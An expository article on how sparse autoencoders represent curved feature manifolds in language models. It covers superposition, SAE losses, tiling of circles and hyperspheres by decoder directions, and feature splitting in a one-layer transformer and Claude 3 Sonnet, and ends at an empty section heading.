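# Feature manifolds in sparse autoencoders and the clustering of decoder directions

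## Sparse autoencoders, decoder directions and feature manifolds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can inspect. Each part is a fixed direction, and the SAE rebuilds each internal state by adding a few of these directions in varying amounts. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, and it assumes that the concepts inside a network are directions too.

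A single direction represents some concepts poorly. Days of the week form a cycle, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) reports that they are arranged in a circle inside two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Researchers call such a curved set a feature manifold. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can only use straight directions to reconstruct a curve, so it may use many of them for a single concept. Some of these directions may then cluster together, and a larger SAE may use its extra capacity to divide concepts it already represented more finely instead of representing new ones.

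### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation vector, where d reaches several thousand in large models. This vector is a point in a d-dimensional activation space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. Researchers often take the vector from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

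Directions in this space seem to carry meaning. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a "furriness" direction as its illustration. If an activation vector extends far along that direction, the model is representing its input as strongly involving fur. The general claim is the linear representation hypothesis, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote it as a sum:

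x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. A feature in this sense is something the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it. Each aᵢ can depend on the text in arbitrarily complicated ways, because only the step from feature values to activation vector has to be linear. One reason to expect this format is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in a single step.

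If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, d dimensions would hold at most d features. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. For a small fixed tolerance, the number of such directions grows exponentially with d. Because these directions can overlap, a readout along one also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it. This interference is small when features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs, because few are active together.

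Elhage and colleagues showed the tradeoff between representing more features and keeping them separate. Their model had two dimensions in which to represent five features of varying importance. When the features were usually present, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour. This much interference is worthwhile only because the features are rarely active together.

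How well the features can be read back also depends on the decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two sparse features that share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers nearly all of the variance in both, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained. The survey therefore defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and one decoder of a stated kind can still read each feature back to within a stated error.

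Superposition would explain why single neurons make poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons don't prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular features also produce neurons with mixed responses if the features are rotated away from the neuron axes, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of their toy results carries over to real networks.

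### The SAE and its loss

Nobody hands the researcher a list of the directions wᵢ. An SAE estimates them from a large sample of activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply the method to language models, and the basic design has changed little since. It has two steps:

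z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Vz + c

The first is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix E, adds a bias b and applies an activation function σ, which sets most entries to zero. The result z has N entries, where N is the width of the SAE and is usually much larger than d. Each entry belongs to one latent, the SAE's basic unit, and the entry is that latent's activation. The second step, the decoder, multiplies z by a matrix V and adds a bias c to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. Written out by columns, the decoder is again a sum:

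x̂ = c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_N v_N

The column vⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. Each latent adds its decoder direction, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction. The reconstruction is thus a sum of the same form as the one in the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers train SAEs hoping that the two sums match term by term, with one latent per feature and vⱼ pointing along the feature's direction wᵢ.

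Training adjusts E, V and the biases to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Ideally S(z) would be the number of active latents, written L0. But L0 changes in whole-number steps, which gives training no useful gradient, so the early SAEs used the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. Training could reduce this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues treat the directions as vectors of length 1.

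L1 has another side effect. Suppose that one latent with a unit direction is active and its correct activation is a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, and the minimum falls at z = a − λ/2, a little short of the right answer every time. Drawbacks of the L1 penalty led Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, to propose a different encoder, and several other designs have followed. Three kinds of activation function account for most of the SAEs in current use:

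- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and passes positive ones through, while the penalty pushes the total activation down.
- TopK keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it fixes the number of active latents directly and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, outputs zero below it and passes the full value above it. Its penalty is usually on the count of active latents.

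An L1 penalty increases with the SAE's total activation, while a TopK SAE can activate a second or third latent without penalty, as long as no more than k are active in total.

Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. In such runs, some latents, called dead latents, stop activating altogether. The encoder is deliberately simple because a more powerful algorithm might extract features that the transformer cannot read. Finding the sparsest combination of known directions that yields a given vector is NP-hard in its exact form, and the transformer cannot be solving that problem internally.

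The SAE loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction but does not refer to the network's own features. An SAE can reconstruct accurately and sparsely while dividing one feature among several latents. This includes feature splitting, where several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent of a small SAE. Even good scores on the usual interpretability tests are limited evidence that latents match the network's features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several tests. Establishing what a decoder direction estimates therefore takes further evidence.

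### Cosine similarity, and why the decoder

The usual way to compare two directions u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, and the denominator removes the effect of length. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, and 0.5 to 60 degrees. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. With d = 4,096, their cosine typically falls within about 0.016 of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 between two particular latents is very unlikely to be due to chance.

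One can compare latents by their encoder directions (rows of the encoder matrix) or their decoder directions (columns of the decoder matrix). Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues and commented on it alongside their paper, describes the encoder as detecting a feature and the decoder as representing it. In his SAE, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5.

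Two features can have similar decoder directions but very different encoder directions. Suppose two features in a plane have decoder directions 60 degrees apart, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.87), so their cosine is 0.5. A detector for the first feature that does not respond to the second must be perpendicular to w₂, so it points along (0.87, −0.5). Likewise, the detector for the second feature points along (0, 1). The cosine between the two detectors is −0.5, so comparing encoder weights would suggest that these two related features are opposed. A real encoder can also use its bias and threshold to suppress interference, so its weights needn't be pushed this far apart, but the effect does occur. A comment under *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's observation that latents with closely related decoder directions had encoder weights offset from each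 other in a way that prevented crosstalk.

Latents can also have similar encoder directions but unrelated decoder directions. More than half of the latents in Nanda's SAE activated on fewer than one input in 10,000, and these rare latents shared almost the same encoder direction. Templeton, Batson and Henighan write in *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning* that the decoder directions of these latents were indistinguishable from random. A search for clusters among encoder weights would have put them in one enormous cluster, even though nobody could interpret them and they add unrelated vectors to the reconstruction. The decoder direction is the relevant one for studying how an SAE divides up a curve, because it determines where each latent's contribution points.

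### Features with more than one dimension

The linear representation hypothesis, as people have usually stated it, bundles two claims together. Engels and colleagues separate them: every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and a model's internal state is a sparse sum of representations. They dispute only the first. Chris Olah of Anthropic came to a similar division in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), partly in response to their paper. On his account a representation is linear in the sense that matters if features combine by addition and if scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. Neither condition requires the feature to be a single direction. (*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a whole family, whose members differ in which representations they count as the same.)

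Dropping the first claim and keeping the second gives the multi-dimensional version. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write it as

x = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + S₃f₃ + … = Σ Sᵢfᵢ

A matrix Sᵢ replaces the single direction wᵢ, and its dᵢ columns span feature i's subspace. A vector fᵢ with dᵢ entries, instead of the single number aᵢ, now gives the position within that subspace. Each feature is still sparse, meaning that fᵢ is zero on all but a small fraction of inputs. If dᵢ = 1 for every feature, the formula reduces to the old one.

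For an idealised day-of-the-week feature, let S have two perpendicular unit columns, s₁ and s₂, and let f = (cos θ, sin θ), where θ increases by a seventh of a turn (about 51 degrees) each day. The feature then contributes cos θ · s₁ + sin θ · s₂ to the activation vector. The cosine similarity between the vectors for Monday and Tuesday is 0.62, and between those for Monday and Thursday it is −0.90. Some of the seven vectors therefore point in nearly opposite directions, even though they all belong to one feature and lie in one plane.

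Engels and colleagues call a feature "irreducible" if no rotation or shift of its coordinates separates it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might roughly be for place names, or shows it to be a mixture of parts that never occur together, like a set of labels for dog breeds. In either of those cases, separate features would describe the situation just as well. The circle is irreducible by this definition, although it can be written arithmetically as two features, cos θ and sin θ. These coordinates are not independent, because sin θ must be 0 when cos θ is 1, and they are not mutually exclusive, because both are nonzero at most angles. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, because a rotated circle is the same circle.

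Engels and colleagues revise the superposition hypothesis to allow for multi-dimensional features. In their version, the hidden state is a sum of many sparse, irreducible, low-dimensional features whose subspaces are nearly perpendicular: any unit vector from one subspace has a dot product of at most some small δ with any unit vector from another. They describe this version as stricter than the original, since one can always rewrite a multi-dimensional feature as a sum of one-dimensional ones. For the same reason, an SAE can reconstruct these features well with a dictionary of single directions, so good reconstruction is little evidence of which description is right.

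### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

A feature manifold is the set of points that a continuously varying feature occupies in activation space. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move along it, and its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because there is one way to move along it, and embedding dimension 2, because it fits in a plane but not in a line. The surface of a ball has intrinsic dimension 2 and embedding dimension 3, and a helix has 1 and 3. A straight segment has 1 and 1, which is why representing a feature with one direction works well for it.

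The meaning of dᵢ varies between papers. Michaud and colleagues use it for the dimension of the subspace. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses dᵢ for the number of intrinsic coordinates and kᵢ for the dimension of the containing subspace. A circle therefore has dᵢ = 2 in the first paper and dᵢ = 1 in the second.

The gap between a manifold's own dimension and the number of dimensions it spans can be much wider than it is for a circle. The curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) is still a single closed loop, with one way to move along it, but it spans four dimensions. A network might use the extra two to make neighbouring values easier to tell apart. Points 30 degrees of θ apart have a cosine similarity of 0.87 on the plain circle and 0.68 on the four-dimensional loop. Olah suspected that real feature manifolds often have more complicated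 embeddings than their basic shape requires. He therefore warned against dismissing the remaining components as noise when a feature projects to a clean circle on its first few principal components (the directions of greatest variance), because the network may need them.

If a feature can be present weakly or strongly, then under Olah's scaling condition every point on the manifold extends into a ray from the origin, and the meaning changes only with the angle. A circle of days with variable intensity fills part of a plane, so its intrinsic dimension rises from 1 to 2 while its embedding dimension stays at 2. On this view, a multi-dimensional feature is something like an infinite, continuous family of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged.

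Olah uses continuity to distinguish one manifold from a group of separate but related features. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a real curve. Seven isolated clusters on a ring, with nothing in between, would be weaker evidence. In mathematics, a manifold has to look like flat space of a fixed dimension around every point, and no finite sample of activation vectors can establish that. Bhalla and colleagues observe that representations appear to lie on curved, low-dimensional structures, but they call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope". They adopt the strict definition as a working assumption and leave open whether real representations satisfy it.

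### One feature or the whole layer

"Manifold" can also mean the set of all activation vectors that a layer produces. This "activation manifold" is different from the manifold of a single feature. In the model of Bhalla and colleagues, an activation vector is a sum of points, one from the manifold of each feature active on that input. If two circular features are active and their circles lie in perpendicular planes, the sums form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with intrinsic dimension 2 and embedding dimension 4. Ten active circles give an object with ten independent ways to move. Other inputs activate other features, so the layer's full set of vectors is a patchwork of such sums. The dimension of that patchwork indicates roughly how many things vary at once, but not whether any one of them varies along a circle. The model also changes the condition for superposition, which now begins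 when the embedding dimensions of all the features add up to more than d.

An SAE receives only these sums, so it has to separate the features and reconstruct each feature's curve from latents that can each contribute only a non-negative multiple of one fixed direction. For a circle, a few latents could span the plane, with several active at every point, or many latents could each cover a short arc, an arrangement known as tiling. Both can reconstruct the curve. The loss penalizes only reconstruction error and the number or size of activations, so it does not directly specify which arrangement the SAE should learn.

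## A circle reconstructed with 4, 8 and 24 latents

Michaud and colleagues studied this choice by training ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle in the plane. The data did not come from a language model, and no second feature competed for latents. SAEs with more latents reached a slightly lower loss by tiling the circle more finely, and the loss could keep falling until there were dozens of latents.

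Four latents are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly. A plane has two axes, and since activations can't be negative, the SAE needs one latent for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative. Once reconstruction is exact, only the sparsity penalty can still fall, so the wider SAEs must be reducing that penalty.

### The saving from each further latent

The size of the saving follows from some trigonometry. Suppose N decoder directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are δ = 360°/N apart. Take a point at an angle φ past one direction, on the way to the next. To reconstruct it exactly from those two directions, the SAE needs the activations

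z₁ = sin(δ − φ) / sin δ and z₂ = sin φ / sin δ

and their sum, which is the L1 cost, simplifies to cos(φ − δ/2) / cos(δ/2). The cost is 1 when the point lies on a decoder direction and highest when it lies midway between two. Averaged over the circle, it is tan(π/N) / (π/N), with the angle in radians.

| Latents (N) | Angle between neighbours | Cosine similarity of neighbours | Arc on which each latent is active | Mean L1 cost |
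|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 180° | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 | 90° | 1.055 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 | 30° | 1.006 |

With four latents, a point midway between two of them needs an activation of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. A latent pointing straight at it would need only 1. The L1 penalty increases with total activation, so adding more directions around the circle lowers the penalty for points that fall between latents.

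The savings shrink quickly as latents are added. The excess over 1 is roughly (π/N)²/3, so doubling the number of latents removes about three quarters of it. Going from 4 to 8 latents saves about 0.055 per added latent, and going from 8 to 24 saves about 0.003. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.127 with 4 latents, 0.105 with 8 and 0.101 with 24. An SAE that ignored the circle would have a loss of 1, so the first four latents account for nearly all of the reduction.

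Two latents are active at almost every point on the circle whether N is 4, 8 or 24, so a penalty on the number of active latents would not favor using more than four in total. An SAE could activate fewer at each point only by using the single nearest latent and accepting some error, which would average 18% of the squared length with 4 latents, 5% with 8 and 0.6% with 24.

All these figures are calculated for an idealised SAE, and Michaud and colleagues do not report them. A real ReLU encoder can produce the ideal activations only at N = 4. For larger N, a latent's ideal activation peaks sharply at its own direction, while a weighted sum plus a bias has a smooth maximum as the input moves around the circle. The calculation therefore explains the direction of the effect and why it is small, but it doesn't predict the losses of trained SAEs.

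### Too few active latents for the dimensions

An SAE that can activate only one latent per input benefits more from tiling the circle. It can reconstruct only points along its decoder directions, so with N evenly spaced directions its worst error on the unit circle is sin(180°/N). Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. Let a feature occupy a subspace of dimension dᵢ, let its vectors have length t, and let at most k latents be active on any input. If k is smaller than dᵢ, then bringing every point of the feature within a distance ε of its reconstruction takes at least

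C · (t/ε)^((dᵢ − k)/k)

decoder directions. The constant C depends on dᵢ, k and how much of the sphere the feature fills, but not on ε.

The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a subspace, and the points of the sphere within ε of that subspace form a band whose area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(dᵢ − k). There are at most kNᵏ ways to choose up to k of the N directions, so there are at most that many bands. Together the bands must cover the feature, so Nᵏ must grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(dᵢ − k). Taking the k-th root gives the bound.

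The exponent is very sensitive to k. For an eight-dimensional feature, demanding ten times less error multiplies the bound by 10 million if one latent may be active, by 1,000 if two may be, by 10 if four may be and by about 1.4 if seven may be. At k = 8 the problem disappears, because eight perpendicular directions reconstruct everything exactly. (The theorem lets coefficients be negative. Ordinary latents would need sixteen directions, with at most eight active at once.)

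The bound assumes what Dalili and Mahdavi call local richness, which means that at length t the feature fills a patch of the sphere in its subspace. A circle in a plane meets this condition, but a closed loop that winds through four dimensions doesn't, because a curve can't fill a patch of a three-dimensional surface. The number of single directions needed to cover a curve is roughly proportional to its length divided by ε, however many dimensions it winds through. The explosive growth can therefore occur for features with many intrinsic dimensions, but a high embedding dimension alone doesn't cause it.

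The paper extends the bound to activation vectors that contain several features plus noise. Interference and noise then count towards ε, which weakens the bound, and k limits the number of active latents for the whole input. The extended bound's condition is hard to satisfy in practice because the paper's GPT-2 SAEs had between 30 and 240 active latents per token. Even for the sparsest of these SAEs, the bound would apply only to a feature with more than 30 dimensions. An input with many features could plausibly leave fewer active latents for each one, but the extension doesn't model this effect.

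They also tried the one-latent case on a group of time-related representations in GPT-2, for which ten dimensions held 90% of the variance. They reconstructed each example by scaling the best single direction out of N. The largest error fell slowly as N grew. According to the theorem, the error at ten dimensions can fall no faster than N^(−1/9), about 7% per doubling of N. They fitted the height of the theoretical curve to the data, so only its slope tests the theory.

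### Why L1 favours a redundant direction

The covering bound doesn't explain the circle with 24 latents, because that SAE could activate two latents at once. Dalili and Mahdavi's other main result comes closer to explaining it. They prove that if a decoder already has a full set of perpendicular directions for a feature, adding another direction in the same subspace lowers the L1-penalised loss, unless the new direction matches an existing one or its opposite.

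The proof makes four assumptions:

- The feature's vectors are uniformly distributed over the whole sphere of radius t in its subspace, which has at least two dimensions.
- Activations can be positive or negative.
- The activations are the best possible ones for each input separately, instead of the output of an encoder.
- λ is positive and less than t/√dᵢ, where the loss is half the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm.

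With perpendicular directions, each coordinate can be fitted separately, and the L1 penalty makes the best activation fall short of the true coordinate by λ. For an input whose coordinates all exceed λ in magnitude, the leftover error is therefore λ along every axis, with the same signs as the input. If a new latent has a unit direction with coordinates c₁, c₂ and so on, and their signs match the input's, the dot product of that direction with the leftover error is λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …). The sum in parentheses exceeds 1 for any unit vector that doesn't lie along an axis, so activating the new latent by a small amount a reduces the error term by more than aλ, while the penalty rises by exactly aλ.

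Writing ‖c‖₁ for the sum of the absolute coordinates, the average saving is at least

(λ²/2) · (‖c‖₁ − 1)² · P

where P is the probability that an input has matching signs and no coordinates below the threshold. This proves that there is a saving but is a poor guide to its size. In the plane, with t = 1 and λ = 0.1, put the new direction at 45 degrees. For an input along that diagonal, the argument guarantees a saving of about 0.0009. If all three activations are free to change, the loss on that input actually falls from 0.131 to 0.095.

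A related theorem covers a decoder of fixed width that consists of the perpendicular directions and spare copies of them. Turning one copy slightly towards the diagonal lowers the loss. Spare latents can therefore move away from being duplicates without the loss first rising, at least when the activations are optimal.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out where this process ends. If two latents with different directions are active on an input, a single latent pointing straight at the input could reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. With enough latents, the best L1 solution therefore has a separate latent for each ray of data (a half-line starting at the decoder bias). Splitting can stop once no input has a leftover error longer than λ. A circle covered by N evenly spaced latents never meets this condition, because the leftover error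 midway between two neighbours has length λ/cos(π/N), which is above λ for every finite N. At N = 24 the excess is less than 1%, so an ideal SAE would never stop splitting latents on the circle, but it would soon gain almost nothing by doing so.

Neither result covers TopK, as Dalili and Mahdavi state. With no penalty on activations and k of at least 2, four latents reduce the loss on the circle to zero, so adding a fifth cannot reduce it further.

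### Loss curves on hyperspheres

A per-feature loss curve shows the loss on a feature as a function of the number of latents allotted to it. For a feature that is simply on or off, the curve is a step, because the first latent removes most of the loss and later ones remove nothing. If the curve for a common manifold keeps sloping downward, an SAE might allot more latents to that manifold instead of to rarer features. Michaud and colleagues built a model of latent allocation around that possibility.

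Training ReLU SAEs on one hypersphere at a time shows what such curves look like. Hyperspheres are the higher-dimensional counterparts of the circle. Every point lay at distance 1 from the centre, and λ was 0.1. On the higher-dimensional hyperspheres, the loss had not plateaued by 10,000 latents. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, the loss in dimensions 6 to 8 fell roughly as n^(−0.05), where n is the number of latents. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in latents removes about a fifth of the loss, and a doubling removes about 3%.

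The earlier calculation suggests why the curve is longer in higher dimensions. With one positive and one negative latent per axis, the mean L1 penalty for exact reconstruction is 1.27 on a circle but 2.33 on a hypersphere in eight dimensions, because a typical point there has components along many axes. The minimum is still 1, so adding latents can reduce the penalty much more in eight dimensions, but it takes vastly more of them to have a decoder direction close to every point.

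### Varying the radius

When the points lay anywhere between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, instead of all at distance 1, the long slopes disappeared. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, probably one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way on both kinds of data. Their penalty used a tanh function, which levels off for large activations and so comes closer to counting active latents than L1 does.

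Michaud and colleagues consider the data with varying radius more realistic, because a language model can represent a feature weakly or strongly. They say this result is probably the strongest argument against the worry that manifolds use up an SAE's latents.

The theory doesn't predict that the trained SAEs would learn only a basis for the thick shell, since an ideal L1 SAE should tile it much as it tiles the thin one. Points at the same angle but different distances from the origin lie on the same ray, so varying the radius doesn't change the number of rays that, according to Dorrell, an ideal SAE should cover. The argument of Dalili and Mahdavi also applies separately at each radius for which λ is small enough.

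The encoder is one candidate explanation. Both theories allow the best activations for each input, but Dorrell notes that a standard encoder further constrains what an SAE learns. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies such constraints more generally and presents an encoder whose latents can be active over more flexible regions.

In the plane, a ReLU latent cannot be active over a narrow angle that stays the same at every radius, because it is active on one side of a straight line. On a circle of fixed radius, that line can cut off an arbitrarily short arc, but the angle of the arc changes with the radius unless the bias is zero. Suppose each of the 24 latents has its bias set so that it is active within 15 degrees of its direction at radius 1. At radius 0.5, none of them is ever active. At radius 2, each is active within 61 degrees of its direction, and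 about eight are active together. With a bias of zero, the line passes through the centre, and the latent is active within 90 degrees of its direction at every radius.

If the SAE had to reconstruct every point of the two-dimensional shell exactly, tiling would not reduce the mean L1 penalty. Each ReLU latent puts a bend in the reconstruction along the line where it switches on. An exact reconstruction has no bends, so latents that switch on along the same line must cancel each other's bends. Two latents with opposite directions do this if they are active on opposite sides of the line, and together they act as one signed coordinate. The pairs must jointly reproduce both axes of the plane, which requires a mean L1 penalty of at least 4/π, or 1.273, per unit of radius. Four latents reach this minimum, so using 24 can't lower the penalty further. This restriction doesn't apply to a thin circle,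 where the reconstruction only has to be accurate at radius 1.

None of these papers confirms this reasoning for the shell experiment. The calculation assumes exact reconstruction, while an SAE trained with λ = 0.1 allows some error. It also doesn't transfer directly to the JumpReLU SAEs, which have a different penalty, although their latents switch on along straight boundaries too. And training may have missed better solutions. A useful test would keep the same data and L1 penalty but optimise the activations separately for each input. If tiling came back, the encoder would be the likely cause of its absence.

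### Would TopK behave differently?

With no encoder biases, doubling an input's length doubles every latent's weighted sum, so their ranking doesn't change and the same k latents stay active. A TopK latent can therefore respond to a narrow angle at every radius, which a ReLU latent can't.

Whether tiling reduces the error depends on k, the number of latents that may be active at once. If k is 1, tiling is the only way to reduce it. If k is 2 or more, four latents reconstruct the whole shell exactly, and the loss is the same for that solution as for any other exact one.

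Dalili and Mahdavi ran two relevant toy experiments, though neither varied the radius separately. In the first, they placed a circle in a 64-dimensional space, added 5% noise and trained a TopK SAE with 256 latents and k = 4. The latents responded to local stretches of the circle, even though k allowed twice as many active latents as the circle needs. A TopK SAE with many spare latents therefore seems able to tile a circle even when k is large enough to make tiling unnecessary. The noise may have given the extra latents something to reconstruct, or training may have settled on one of many almost equally good solutions.

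In the second experiment, each input was a sum of four features drawn from a set of 256, with dimensions from 1 to 16, plus a little noise. The SAE had 4,096 latents. For each feature they counted the latents that supplied 90% of the summed squared contributions inside its subspace:

| Active latents (k) | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
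| 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

With k = 64 the count is close to two latents per dimension throughout, which is where the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also levelled off. This suggests that TopK also settles on a basis when k is large enough, though the SAE may have had too few latents to do anything else. If the features were spread evenly over the 16 possible dimensionalities, two latents per dimension would take 4,352 latents, slightly more than the SAE had.

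The jump to 646.8 is loosely consistent with the covering bound, since it appears in the largest features when the budget tightens. But many of the latents counted for each 16-dimensional feature must be shared with other features. On the same assumption there would be 16 such features, and giving each its own 647 latents would take over 10,000. The SAE also reconstructed these features badly, with the variance it explained inside their subspaces dropping from 92.6% to 47.1%. It seems to have failed to represent each feature, with many latents making small contributions, rather than covered it finely.

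### Curves that wind through more dimensions

The shells in these experiments fill their subspaces, but a real feature manifold may not. Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure what happens when a manifold with few intrinsic dimensions "ripples" through many other dimensions.

The encoder argument gives some reason to think ripples matter. Consider the loop (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ), scaled by a varying intensity. A ReLU latent with no bias can compute cos θ + cos 2θ, which is positive only within 60 degrees of θ = 0, and scaling the loop doesn't change that. On a plain circle, the same kind of latent is active within 90 degrees. The extra dimensions let a latent be active on a shorter arc at every intensity, and loops with more harmonics allow even shorter arcs. An SAE might therefore keep adding latents to a rippled manifold, whereas it would stop at four on a plain circle of varying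 radius.

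## Feature splitting in a one-layer transformer and in Claude 3 Sonnet

The idea that an SAE might divide a curve among many latents predates the circle experiments. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues observed feature splitting in SAEs of increasing width trained on the same one-layer transformer, and suggested continuous features as one possible cause.

### How a base64 latent split

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which was active on all the tokens in such strings. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered about the same tokens. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. This pattern wasn't obvious until the researchers noticed that the latent responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which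 decodes to six spaces. An SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

The letter latent and the digit latent promote nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to digits. This split reflects a real difference in the transformer's predictions, which Bricken and colleagues trace to the tokenizer. The tokenizer would have merged two consecutive digits into one token, so the token after a single digit won't be another digit.

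They also mapped all the decoder directions from the three SAEs using UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional points into a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. The base64 latents formed a tight cluster, and so did the latents for Arabic script. They favour the explanation that the latents in each cluster have similar effects on the output, which requires similar directions in the layer.

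A latent for "the" in mathematical prose promoted words like "denominator" and "theorem". The widest SAE had related but more specific latents for machine learning ("dataset", "classifier"), abstract algebra ("quotient", "subgroup") and gravitation ("Lagrangian", "spacetime"). Some latents in the wider SAEs descended from more than one latent in a narrower SAE, so the splitting did not form a strict tree.

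Bricken and colleagues offer two explanations of feature splitting. In the first, an SAE of unlimited width would find an ideal set of features, many of which lie close together, and a narrower SAE represents them more coarsely. In the second, some features are higher-dimensional "feature manifolds", which may have no unique description as a finite number of one-dimensional features. They tentatively suggest that such manifolds could explain why features keep splitting. If so, it may not make sense to ask for the correct number of features. They add that the two explanations can overlap, because the region spanned by several correlated features could count as a manifold.

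### San Francisco in three SAEs

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for the same effect in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream halfway through the model:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
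| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" explored a latent's neighbourhood by finding the latents whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity with its own. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks, were close to a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still.

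The smallest SAE had one San Francisco latent in this neighbourhood, which split into two in the middle SAE and eleven in the largest. The number of live latents grew by a similar factor between the smallest and largest SAEs, so San Francisco latents made up about the same share of them in both, though one example can't establish a trend. The larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart among nearby latents in the smallest.

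Many concepts still had no latent of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They also found that SAEs are much less likely to have latents for concepts that are rare in the training data, so the other boroughs may be missing because they are rare, not because latents for San Francisco took their place.

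Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work lists more neighbours of the bridge latent, including the Golden State Warriors, Governor Gavin Newsom and the film *Vertigo*. These are all connected to San Francisco, but they don't lie along any obvious scale. Decoder directions can evidently be close just because their latents share a subject.

### Matching latents by maximum cosine similarity

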